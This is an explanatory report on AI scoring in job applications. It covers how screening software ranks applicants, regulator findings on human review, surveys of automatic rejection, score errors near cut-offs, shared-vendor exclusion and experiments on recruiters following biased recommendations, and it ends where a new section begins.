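# AI scores in hiring: whether they may reject applicants, and what must be explained

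## How hiring software scores applicants and what role the score can have

Many employers use software to estimate how well each applicant would suit a job. The estimate, or score, may be a number, a place in a ranking or a category such as red, amber or green. Some employers show the score to a recruiter alongside the application. Others have the software mark applicants who should not go forward, and some reject applicants with low scores without anyone opening their applications. People disagree about which of these uses employers should be allowed, and about how much recruiters and applicants should be told about where a score came from.

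Employers usually buy such software to handle large numbers of applications. Goldman Sachs had 360,000 applicants for 2,600 internships in 2025, according to a USA TODAY report carried by Money Talks News (2026). The same report cites the recruiting platform Ashby's finding that recruiters now review almost 200 more applications per job than they did in 2021. TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (2026) reports that Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, surveyed more than 1,300 recruiters and found that 79% of hirers use AI, typically to filter applications. According to the same article, Greenhouse's chief executive says that five applications in 100 reach an interview. The exact share of hirers using AI remains uncertain, because the 79% comes from a vendor's survey and depends on what counts as AI.

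### One application, from form to interview

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a fairly detailed account of how employers arrange the process on 31 March 2026 (Carter, 2026). It contacted 37 employers during 2025, met 16 of them by video and corresponded with the other 21 (ICO, *Introduction*). The ICO picked employers that it thought likely to use automated tools, so its findings show how such employers work but not how common they are.

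The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. One person spending five minutes on each application would need more than 800 hours to read them all. Applicants to such a scheme fill in a web form and upload a CV. Both go into an applicant tracking system, the database where the employer stores applications and records each one's progress.

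Applicants next answer yes-or-no eligibility questions, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK or hold a qualification that the job requires. Recruiters call these kill questions or knockout questions because the wrong answer ends the application at once. The ICO does not treat that outcome as a decision in the legal sense, because the software applies a fixed rule and evaluates nothing. The outcome is not a score either, because the software does not estimate how suitable the applicant is.

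Applicants who pass go on to the stage that produces the score. In the ICO's example, they complete an assessment of personality traits that the company thinks desirable for the role. Other employers score the CV, a set of online games, written answers to questions, or an interview transcript. Employers tend to place this stage early, before applicants have dealt directly with anyone at the company.

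The scores then appear on a dashboard. In a case from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the recruiting manager sees a colour for each applicant and can open the applicant's answers. The reviewer is the recruiter or hiring manager who sees the score and may depart from it. The reviewer selects the applicants who go on to an interview and perhaps an offer.

The order of hiring stages can vary. HireVue, which began with recorded video interviews in 2004, now offers interviews conducted by AI, and Amazon launched a similar service, Connect Talent, in September 2026. With these products, the first interview can be the scored stage, and the applicant may finish it without speaking to a human.

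### What the software computes

The simplest method is keyword matching. The employer lists criteria, the software searches each CV for them, and the score rises with each match. *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, a guide from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes this as how most screening tools work. A recruiter can also give the criteria different weights, so that the score becomes a weighted sum:

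score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures how far the applicant shows a feature, and each w is the importance the recruiter has given that feature. The "fit" scores that the ICO came across use weights like these, set by recruiters for features such as being adaptable or resourceful. A related method, CV matching, measures how close the meaning of a CV is to that of an ideal CV chosen in advance, so an applicant can score well without using the exact keywords.

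Other systems learn the weights from data about people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the vendor pymetrics, drawing on records of about 4 million applications that went through the vendor from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell current employees in the role from random profiles in its database, using the game data of at least 50 employees as positive examples and the random profiles as negative ones. The model then gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1.

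A high score from such a model means that the applicant plays the games the way the employer's chosen staff do. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether people who play that way are good at the job. A model trained on an employer's past choices can also learn any prejudice that went into them. Amazon abandoned an earlier hiring tool, unrelated to Connect Talent, after finding that it was biased against women.

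The newest method uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The software gives the model the job description and the CV or interview answers, and the model produces a rating. HireVue builds its product on another company's language model, and Talenteria does so at least in part. For *Humanless Resources*, the campaign group Privacy International tested Talenteria and a second platform in January and February 2026. It posted ten identical job listings and sent each one a test candidate with the same CV. The scores differed on both platforms, and on Talenteria the gap was large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. Generic CVs written by ChatGPT also scored higher than the human-written originals, although they left out the names of employers and universities.

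It is unclear how much of Talenteria's scoring runs on ChatGPT, so the test does not show that the language model caused the variation. Unlike Talenteria's scoring, a pymetrics model gives the same game data the same score every time, so Bommasani and colleagues could work out how each applicant would have fared in every other job in the records.

### Five roles for a score

None of these methods settles what happens to an applicant with a low score. The employer settles that, and the possibilities fall into five roles:

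1. Information without an evaluation. The software transcribes an interview, summarises a CV or extracts dates and qualifications, and the reviewer does all the judging.
2. A score or ranking. The reviewer sees a number, rank or colour for each applicant, with no advice on what to do about it.
3. A recommendation to advance only. The software marks some applicants as worth taking forward and attaches nothing negative to the rest, whom a human considers in the ordinary way.
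4. A recommendation to reject, with a human decision. The software marks some applicants as people who should not go forward, and the reviewer confirms or overrules this.
5. Automatic rejection. The score ends the application, and the rejection takes effect without a human considering the applicant.

In roles 2, 3 and 4 the score is advisory, which means that formally it only informs a human who makes the decision.

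Real products do not always fit clearly into one role. HireVue's chief evangelist, Dina Taylor, told USA TODAY that its AI does not class answers as good or bad, which would put the product in role 1. Taylor also said that it gives the recruiter information about how applicants did against the job requirements. Such information is already close to an evaluation. Recommending some applicants can also amount to rejecting the others, because places are limited. If the software recommends 200 people for 100 places, the other applicants are effectively rejected unless someone reads their applications.

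The role of a score depends more on the employer's procedure than on the software. Pymetrics advised splitting its scores at 0.5 into "recommend" and "do not recommend". A dividing line below which an applicant does not go forward is called a cut-off. Some clients preferred three colours and others five bands. About 42% of applications fell into "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, which they argue is too many for anyone to review. This assumption is reasonable, but their records cannot confirm it because they contain only the vendor's recommendations, not the employers' final decisions.

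The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, draft guidance that predates a 2025 change in the law, gives the example of an IT company that uses software to mark a multiple-choice aptitude test and rank the applicants. The score has role 2 if the company interviews everyone and treats the result as one factor among several, and role 5 if it rejects the lower half without a human considering their overall performance.

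A score stays in role 5 even if applicants can appeal, because the rejection takes effect first. In another of the ICO's examples, a financial firm removes applicants who miss the minimum criteria, using software that is 99.9% accurate. It may wrongly remove about 20 of 20,000 applicants, assuming every error is a wrongful rejection, and each of them can ask a human to look again. It is hard to establish how often employers reject people automatically. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals reported that they automate rejections entirely.

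### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and the selection-rate ratio

When a human makes the decision, the score can still mislead them through automation bias. This is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, when other evidence should lead to a different judgment. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links it to errors of commission and omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by rejecting a strong applicant because the software gave them a low score, and an error of omission by never opening a strong application because the software did not rank it near the top.

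Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people discount a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. A manager who ignores a well-tested skills score because an applicant seemed likeable on the phone may be showing this aversion.

Applying either term requires knowing whether the score or the reviewer was more accurate, not just whether they agreed. Employers seldom find out, because they do not see how the people they rejected would have done in the job.

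The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's, usually that of the group with the highest rate. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a procedure that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, which makes the ratio 67/90, or 0.74.

US practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which is known as the "four-fifths rule". The rule comes from 1978 guidelines that were still in force in the text of EEOC (2024), published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Under the guidelines, the threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count against an employer if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer can also defend a procedure with a low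 ratio by showing that it is a valid test for the job.

The measured racial disparity depends on whether applications are pooled across positions. Across all the pymetrics applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions with enough data.

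The cut-off also affects the ratio between two groups' pass rates. If 60% of one group and 50% of another score above the cut-off, the ratio is 0.83. If the employer raises the cut-off until 20% and 12% pass, the ratio drops to 0.6, although nobody's score has changed.

The rule may soon lose its official basis. On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, and it projected in its agenda that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Applicants could still sue over unequal effects, because that right comes from the Civil Rights Act.

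### Explanations and the two disputes

An explanation of a score can be for the reviewer or the applicant, and it can cover the system in general or a single result. The UK government guide gives an example of a general explanation for reviewers. Staff trying out headhunting software cannot tell why it recommends particular people, so the employer finds out from the supplier how the software weights skills and experience, and adds this to their training. With an explanation of a single result, the reviewer would learn why an applicant scored 62 and not 80. Privacy International found little or no explanation of this kind on the two platforms it tested.

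A general explanation covers what information the software uses, what criteria it uses to select or reject applicants, and how far a human is involved. An explanation of a single result covers why a particular person's application failed. A notice that the employer uses AI includes neither explanation, but without it an applicant would hardly know to ask for one.

How useful a general explanation is depends on the software. In the ICO's example of the financial firm, applicants who know that the software removes only people below the minimum criteria can check their CVs against those criteria and object. An applicant rejected by a pymetrics model could not do this, because even if they knew that the model compares their game data with that of current staff, they could not tell which part of their play lowered the score or whether the score was a mistake.

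One of the two disputes is about which of the five roles employers should be allowed to give a score. The answer depends largely on whether a human decision adds anything once the reviewer has seen a low score. The ICO found that managers often barely look at low scorers. It also depends on whether the human judgment that would replace the score is more accurate or fairer. The EU lists recruitment tools as high-risk systems, but that doesn't settle which roles are acceptable.

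The other dispute is about what explanation each person is owed. A reviewer needs enough to recognise when a score is wrong. An applicant may want to contest the rejection, do better next time, or find out whether the employer discriminated, and a single explanation may not serve all three purposes. The two disputes are connected. Many employers told the ICO that their software only supported human decisions, so they had not given applicants the information about its logic that UK law requires for automated decisions.

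## How a low score excludes an applicant when a human formally decides

When a score is advisory, an applicant goes forward only if a reviewer opens the application and then decides to advance it. The chance of advancing is therefore a product:

chance of advancing = chance that a reviewer reads the application × chance of advancing once read

An applicant's chance of advancing depends on whether a reviewer reads the application and, if so, how the reviewer judges it. Whether it is read depends largely on rank, because a reviewer with a sorted list usually starts at the top and stops before the end. An application near the bottom of a long list may have no chance of being read, and then its quality makes no difference. This can happen even if the software doesn't label anyone as rejected.

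### 10,000 applications and time to read 500

The ICO's example of 10,000 applications for 100 places shows how large the effect can be. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 833 hours, or almost 21 weeks of full-time work. Suppose the reviewer has about one week and reads only the 500 highest-scoring applications, which takes 42 hours. The other 9,500 applicants are rejected without anyone reading their applications.

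Suppose also that the reviewer invites 300 of the 500 to an interview. Applicants in the top 500 then had a 60% chance of an interview on average, and the applicant ranked 501st had none, even though that applicant may have scored only a fraction of a point below the 500th. The employer can truthfully say that a human chose all 300 interviewees and that a human clicked the button that rejected everyone else.

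A reviewer with time to read only 500 of 10,000 applications will leave 9,500 unread with or without the software. If the reviewer picked the 500 at random, every application would have a 5% chance of being read. With the ranking, the reviewer reads the top 500 and none of the others. This benefits the employer if the score picks out better applicants, and it probably helps most strong applicants too. But if the software wrongly gives a strong applicant a low score, that person's application has no chance of being read, so the reviewer never sees the evidence of the mistake.

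How far down the list a reviewer reads depends partly on whether they want the best candidates or just enough acceptable ones. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) draws on work with the human resources department of a large European company, where recruiters aimed to spend one minute on each candidate. Even at that speed, 10,000 applications would take 167 hours. The recruiters searched either all or part of the pool, and the paper models both approaches. In a "best-k" search, the reviewer evaluates everyone and takes the k best. In a "good-k" search, the reviewer works down the list and stops after finding k people who meet a minimum standard.

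In a good-k search, an applicant's chances depend on how good the applications ranked above theirs are. The reviewer in the example wants 300 interviewees and finds 60% of applications good enough, so they stop after reading 500. If 75% were good enough, the reviewer would stop after 400 and would not read the applications ranked 401st to 500th.

This kind of exclusion can happen without a score. Recruiters at the European company could, for example, sort candidates by last name. Alvarez and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who tires while working down the list, and found that this reviewer treats similar candidates differently depending on their position. Because the simulation assumes fatigue, it shows how tiredness would affect the results but doesn't measure how tired real recruiters get.

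In research on rankings, "exposure" means the attention a position attracts. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) adopts Singh and Joachims's (2018) argument that fairness in a ranking should be about exposure, because recruiters give most of their attention to the top candidates whether or not they hire them. By this measure, a tool could recommend equal shares of men and women and still disadvantage women by ranking them lower among those it recommends.

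A low rank hurts an applicant less when fewer people apply. *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025), cited by Bommasani and colleagues, reports that with fewer applications, candidates in the bottom half of a ranking can still make the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. The same software can therefore have a mild influence on the shortlist for one vacancy and reject low-ranked applicants almost automatically for another.

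### What the ICO found about low scorers

The example of the 10,000 applications comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which also contains the best available evidence on how managers use scores. The participating employers volunteered, and the ICO says the work was neither an audit nor an investigation.

Most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select applicants for the next stage by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring applicants. Employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO concluded that many employers were probably making automated decisions without realising it.

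In one case, the manager sees each applicant marked red, amber or green and is trained to review everyone. But the manager starts with the green applications, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each one, because the test in UK law is whether the human involvement was meaningful.

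The ICO contrasts this with an employer whose tool ranks applicants by their interview answers. There, a recruiter reviews every applicant's score, profile and answers alongside other material, such as CVs, before deciding about each person. The software does much the same job in both cases, but in the second a recruiter also reads the low scorers' applications. A single hiring round can contain both kinds of decision if a manager properly considers the applicants marked green but rejects those marked red on the colour alone.

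The ICO does not say how many employers worked like the one in the red, amber and green case, or how many low-scoring applications went unread. It examined procedures, not outcomes, so it has no examples of a good applicant who lost a job this way. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably not the most careless ones, so the problem could be worse elsewhere, but nobody has measured this. Kathleen Creel, one of Bommasani's co-authors, also doubts that many recruiters look at people with low scores, according to the USA TODAY report carried by Money Talks News.

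Yes-or-no eligibility questions also exclude people whose applications nobody has read, but the ICO does not count the result as a decision, because applying a fixed rule involves no evaluation. These questions differ from scores in practice too, since an applicant who has the right to work passes however many other people apply, and one who fails can usually tell why.

Knockout questions are harder to distinguish from evaluations when software judges a free-text answer. Talenteria, one of the two platforms that Privacy International tested, let employers set knockout questions with short written answers. The testers asked which coding languages a candidate knew and gave "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. A candidate who listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL received one star out of four and the label "No match", partly for leaving out Java and C#. Talenteria replied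 that it intends these questions for strict requirements such as licences and work permits, but the free trial's setup page did not say so. An employer that used the feature as the testers did would be rejecting applicants based on an evaluation.

### Why surveys of automatic rejection disagree

Surveys give very different answers on how often employers skip the human step altogether. Most come from companies that offer CV templates or CV-writing help: Resume Builder's *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in Hiring in 2025*, a survey by Resume Templates, MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* and Enhancv's *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, which is reported in The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters*.

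| Survey | Who answered | Automatic rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Resume Builder | 948 US business leaders, October 2024 | 21% at all stages, plus 50% at CV screening only |
| Resume Templates | Nearly 1,400 full-time workers, 2025 | 35% at any stage, plus 39% at initial stages only |
| Zinc, in The Global Recruiter | 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals | 37% "automate rejections entirely" |
| MyPerfectResume | 1,000 US HR employees, March 2026 | 65% before a person sees the applicant |
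| Enhancv | 25 US recruiters, September to October 2025 | 8% (two recruiters), on the content of a CV |

Part of the disagreement comes from which figure people quote. In Resume Builder's survey, 21% of companies let software reject people at every stage of hiring, another 50% let it do so when screening CVs, and 29% involve a human in every rejection. The survey's press release, *Majority of companies are having AI reject candidates without human oversight* (2024), takes its title from the combined 71%. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study of how people respond to biased recommendations, cite only the 21% and infer that human review is widespread. The full results suggest that it is not, at least when companies screen CVs.

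The percentages also have different bases. Resume Templates found that 57% of companies use AI in hiring, and its 35% and 39% are shares of those companies. Together they equal about 42% of all companies. Resume Builder's figures probably work the same way, since only 51% of the companies in its survey used AI. If so, its combined 71% is about 36% of all companies.

Respondents may also have understood the questions differently. HR Dive's report on the Resume Templates survey says the companies reject candidates "based on AI recommendations", while Resume Templates says they do so without human oversight. A company where a manager confirms each recommendation fits the first description but not the second. "Automate rejections entirely" could mean that software chooses whom to reject, or only that it sends the emails.

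The widest gap is between MyPerfectResume's 65% and Enhancv's 8%, and eligibility questions may explain a lot of it. Enhancv counted only rejections based on a CV's content, such as a rule that rejects anyone whose match score is under 75%. It left out eligibility questions, which 84% of its recruiters use. A manager whose system removes people without a work permit might well have told MyPerfectResume that AI rejects applicants before anyone sees them. Enhancv's 8% is also just two of 25 recruiters, which even in a random sample would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 26%.

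Of the 25 recruiters in the Enhancv interviews, 23 do not let software reject people on content, but several recruiters described vacancies with 1,000 or 2,000 applicants. A low match score can then send an application to the bottom of the pile, and recruiters stop reading once they have a strong shortlist. One vice president of human resources called it "first-come, first-served", and about half of the recruiters said applying early improves a candidate's chances. An employer like this could truthfully answer no to every question in the table and still leave most of its applications unread. None of the surveys reports how many applications nobody opens.

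### Errors near the cut-off

Leaving low-scoring applications unread would matter less if the scores were accurate. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 47% of employers said that AI may have filtered out candidates they would have advanced. Greenhouse found that only 21% of recruiters and hiring managers were very confident that their systems were not filtering out qualified people (this figure is unrelated to Resume Builder's 21%). These survey answers are only impressions, but simple arithmetic shows that any imperfect score will reject some people by mistake.

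Suppose that a score equals the applicant's true suitability plus a random error, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. Psychologists call the standard deviation of these errors the standard error of measurement. They estimate it from how consistently a test scores the same people:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error is 10 × √(1 − 0.84), or 4 points. With a cut-off of 60, an applicant who deserves a 64 fails whenever error lowers the score by more than 4 points, which happens 16% of the time. An applicant who deserves a 68 fails about 2% of the time, and one who deserves exactly 60 fails half the time.

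*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) applies this method to language models that rate résumés, using repeated trials to measure their reliability. The method detects only errors that vary between trials. A tool that gives the same person the same wrong score every time would look perfectly reliable, so the true margin of error can be larger than the measured one.

The 16% chance of wrongful rejection matters much more if other employers repeat the same error. Suppose the applicant who deserves a 64 applies to five employers, all with a cut-off of 60. If the employers use different tools with independent errors, the chance that all five wrongly reject the applicant is 0.16 to the fifth power, or about one in 10,000. If all five use one shared score, the chance stays at 16%, or about one in six. The errors of real tools are probably partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair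 of errors, the chance is about one in 67.

Independent errors have a drawback for employers, because they give unsuitable applicants more chances to pass. An applicant who deserves a 56, one standard deviation of error below the cut-off, has a 58% chance of passing at least one of five independent tools, compared with 16% when the employers share a score. A shared score makes such mistakes less likely, but it also shuts out some suitable people everywhere it is used.

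*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that language models were less accurate at choosing the better of two candidates when their résumés were more similar. One candidate in each pair was clearly better qualified, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate 96% of the time on average. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are usually similar, so that average is a poor guide to how accurately a model ranks them.

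The order in which a model sees résumés can also change the result. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four language models compared résumés in pairs, and all four chose the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. When the stronger résumé came first, two of the models chose it less often than the weaker one. An employer whose software ranks applicants through such comparisons could leave a résumé unread because of the order in which the software loaded the files.

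### The same CV above and below a cut-off

In Privacy International's test with identical CVs, a score crossed a cut-off even though nothing about the applicant had changed. The test covered two jobs, a technologist and a legal officer, with ten identical listings and candidates for each. It was run on Talenteria and on Manatal, an applicant tracking system that also gives match scores.

On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologists a match of 28%. When the testers later submitted the same CV ten times to a single Talenteria listing, the scores still varied, so small differences between the listings cannot fully explain the variation.

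The testers then set a cut-off of 6 on Talenteria. Two of the ten legal officer submissions scored below it. The technologist's scores had varied almost as much, but they were too far below 6 for the variation to change the outcome. This fits the arithmetic, although ten submissions are too few to estimate how often a borderline applicant would fail.

Talenteria also applied the cut-off wrongly. All ten technologists should have gone into the reject folder, but only two did. Both had scored 2.83, yet other candidates with the same score were left out. The software also left three legal officers uncategorised, two with scores below 6 and one with a 7. A recruiter who relied on the folders would therefore not have followed the scores or the cut-off.

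AI interviews had the same problem. The testers gave identical scripted answers across 16 sessions on Talenteria, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. In some sessions the interviewer asked the same question twice or stalled until the candidate prompted it, which could unsettle a real applicant.

Privacy International's test used free trials and had no independent measure of what each CV deserved, so it can show that the scores were inconsistent but not which ones were wrong. Talenteria replied that it has since replaced its GPT-4-generation model with GPT-5, updated its scoring and let recruiters override scores, so the scores may now vary more or less than they did in the test. It also said it releases a new version about once a month. If an update arrives while a vacancy is open, different versions could score two applicants for the same job.

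### Repeated rejection by a shared vendor

Variable scores at least give an applicant a fresh chance at the next employer. The pymetrics models do not vary in this way, and many employers bought them, so Bommasani and colleagues could check whether the same people kept failing. Their records cover 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game data and reused it for any application in the next 330 days, so someone who played badly could not replace the result during that time.

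Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% (about 21 people) received none. The researchers compared these rates with a baseline in which each position keeps its own rejection rate but the outcomes are independent of each other. Applicants were rejected for every position they applied to more often than the baseline predicts, however many applications they had made. A rough baseline calculation using the average rejection rate of 41.8% for every position gives 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten.

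When people applied to two pymetrics clients, different models usually scored them, using the same game data and giving similar weight to the same features. The models' errors were therefore correlated but not identical, as in the one-in-67 case above. Only 42 models served more than one company, and very few people applied to two employers that shared a model. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) is thus usually wrong when it explains the result by saying that these applicants get the same score twice. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

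The share of repeated rejection that comes from sharing a vendor is harder to determine. The researchers point to an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies did not all use the same vendor, and assuming that they decided independently predicted the results well. Among fictional applicants with four applications, this assumption predicted that 33.3% would hear from nobody, and 28.9% actually heard from nobody.

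However, Kline's team designed its résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and those differences cause some people to be rejected repeatedly even if employers decide independently. Suppose that half of all applicants face a 62% chance of rejection at each employer, because they are less qualified, and the other half face 22%. The average is 42%, close to the pymetrics rate. If four employers decided independently, 7.5% of applicants would be rejected by all four, compared with 3% if everyone had the same chance. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicant quality and that this affects their finding. Their data show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how much of the clustering is unjustified.

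The same data show racial disparities even without comparisons between employers. The researchers calculated that if every group had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group in the positions with adverse impact, an additional 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have received a recommendation. These applications received low scores before any person read them, and a reviewer who looked only at recommended candidates would not have noticed who was missing.

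Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, overstates the evidence when it says that the tools shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply. The records include the vendor's recommendations but not the employers' decisions, and 84% of applicants applied only once. The researchers also ran a simulation in which 495 models assessed 939 applicants, and even the least successful applicant received recommendations from 52 models, or 11%.

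Most people cannot apply to 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated a narrower search. They limited each person to models that had assessed at least one other applicant who also faced a model from the person's real applications. People then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. The average applicant in the records had made 1.24 applications. A recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that a recruiter may read, so getting an interview would take more applications.

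Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether shared tools exclude more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Rejection by one employer also does not imply rejection by the next, because once the first employer hires its top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the same list for the second. They accept that a shared tool excludes more people if every employer hires anyone above a fixed cut-off. But they point out that this assumes there are more jobs when the tools differ, and there is no evidence for that.

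The argument is convincing about the total number of people without jobs. It also applies to the five-employer example, because someone else would have filled the places that the wrongly rejected applicant lost. It is a weaker answer to that applicant's complaint, because one error loses the applicant five chances when the employers share a score. Hedden and Raghavan would reply that a chance of having an application read is worth little to someone who would not have got the job anyway. That is true of many low scorers, but not of a suitable applicant whom the software underrated.

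Hedden and Raghavan find it a more persuasive objection to shared tools that several different algorithms contain more information about applicants than a single one of similar quality. A vendor could in principle combine many algorithms into one tool that does at least as well, but they say it is unclear whether this is feasible.

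## How recruiters respond to scores and recommendations

Even when a reviewer opens a low-scoring application, the score may affect how they judge it. Researchers have studied this using paid volunteers, professional recruiters and records from a Danish job portal. In some studies people copied the software's preferences almost exactly, and in others recruiters partly corrected them. Much of the disagreement between the studies arises because reviewers had different tasks and saw different information.

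### Automation bias before hiring software

The idea of automation bias comes largely from research on aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. People with the computer, which was very reliable but not perfect, did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the computer failed to announce, and they followed its recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

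In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described these as errors of omission and commission and concluded that both experts and novices make them. They also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, as happens when a recruiter has several vacancies to fill.

For an applicant whom the software never recommends, errors of omission usually matter more than errors of commission. A reviewer makes an error of omission by overlooking a strong applicant when no label prompts them to look. If the software had labelled the same applicant "do not recommend" and the reviewer had followed that wrong advice, that would be an error of commission, with the same result for the applicant.

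An employer can count how often reviewers overrule a label, but when nobody looks at an applicant, there is no decision to count. Most hiring experiments don't capture these cases either, because they show every participant all the CVs. They measure how advice affects judgments of applicants people are looking at, so they probably understate its effect on applicants nobody looks at.

### Recommendations that favour one race

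Wilson and colleagues tested what people do when the advice favours one racial group. They recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and analysed the choices of 528 of them in 1,526 scenarios. The vacancies covered eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

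In each scenario, the participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to White men, and two belonged to men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and memberships of student and heritage associations signalled the candidates' race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose that person. In the remaining scenarios, participants had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two places.

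The researchers simulated the AI so that they could set its preferences. Each participant first saw a scenario without advice, followed by three with advice in random order. In one, the software recommended one man from each group. In another, it recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. In the third, it favoured one group some of the time, at rates taken from tests of three language models from 2023 and 2024, which had favoured White candidates between 61% and 84% of the time. Those rates come from older models and are weak evidence of how current software behaves.

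The table gives the results for the well-paid jobs. The last column shows the selection-rate ratio, which is the rate for the group that participants chose less often divided by the rate for the other group.

| Simulated advice | White candidates got two of the three places | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.99 |
| One man from each group | 49% | 0.98 |
| Usually favours White candidates | 75% | 0.71 |
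| Always favours White candidates | 90% | 0.58 |
| Usually favours the other group | 25% | 0.71 |
| Always favours the other group | 9% | 0.57 |

Even a participant who always followed the advice had to give one of the three places to the other group, so the 90% isn't the share of chosen candidates who were White. If White candidates get two places in 90.4% of scenarios, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others has a 55% chance. The ratio of those chances, 0.58, is still far below four-fifths and close to 0.5, the lowest this design allows.

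For the poorly paid jobs, participants followed one-sided advice about 85% of the time. When the software favoured a group only some of the time, participants favoured that group at a rate not significantly different from the software's. They resisted slightly when the advice was completely one-sided, but their choices still reflected most of the software's preference.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. ChatGPT-4o had written eight work histories for each occupation, 40 people had rated them, and the researchers had kept the four with the most similar ratings. Someone who sees no difference between two candidates may reasonably use a recommendation as a tie-breaker. The experiment therefore cannot show that people would pass over a better candidate because software recommended someone else.

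It does matter for applicants near a cut-off, who tend to resemble each other. It also shows how a disparity can build up even when no single choice looks wrong. A manager who fills one vacancy from two equally good candidates cannot know that the same software has swayed hundreds of similar choices in the same direction.

Asked about their experience in hiring or managing employees, 39% of participants said "a small amount", the most common answer. Participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and nobody's job depended on their choices. Hiring experience made no significant difference within the sample, which slightly supports applying the result to professional recruiters, but the sample probably included few people who screen CVs for a living.

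Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories, here racial groups and social status. Employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. When participants took it first, their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs rose by about 13%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, their preference for Asian candidates in poorly paid jobs fell by a similar amount.

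This is weak evidence that the test helps. Task order and job status had a significant combined effect, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices. The effect concerned stereotypes about jobs, so it gives little reason to think the test made anyone less likely to follow the software.

### Wrong advice when one candidate is better

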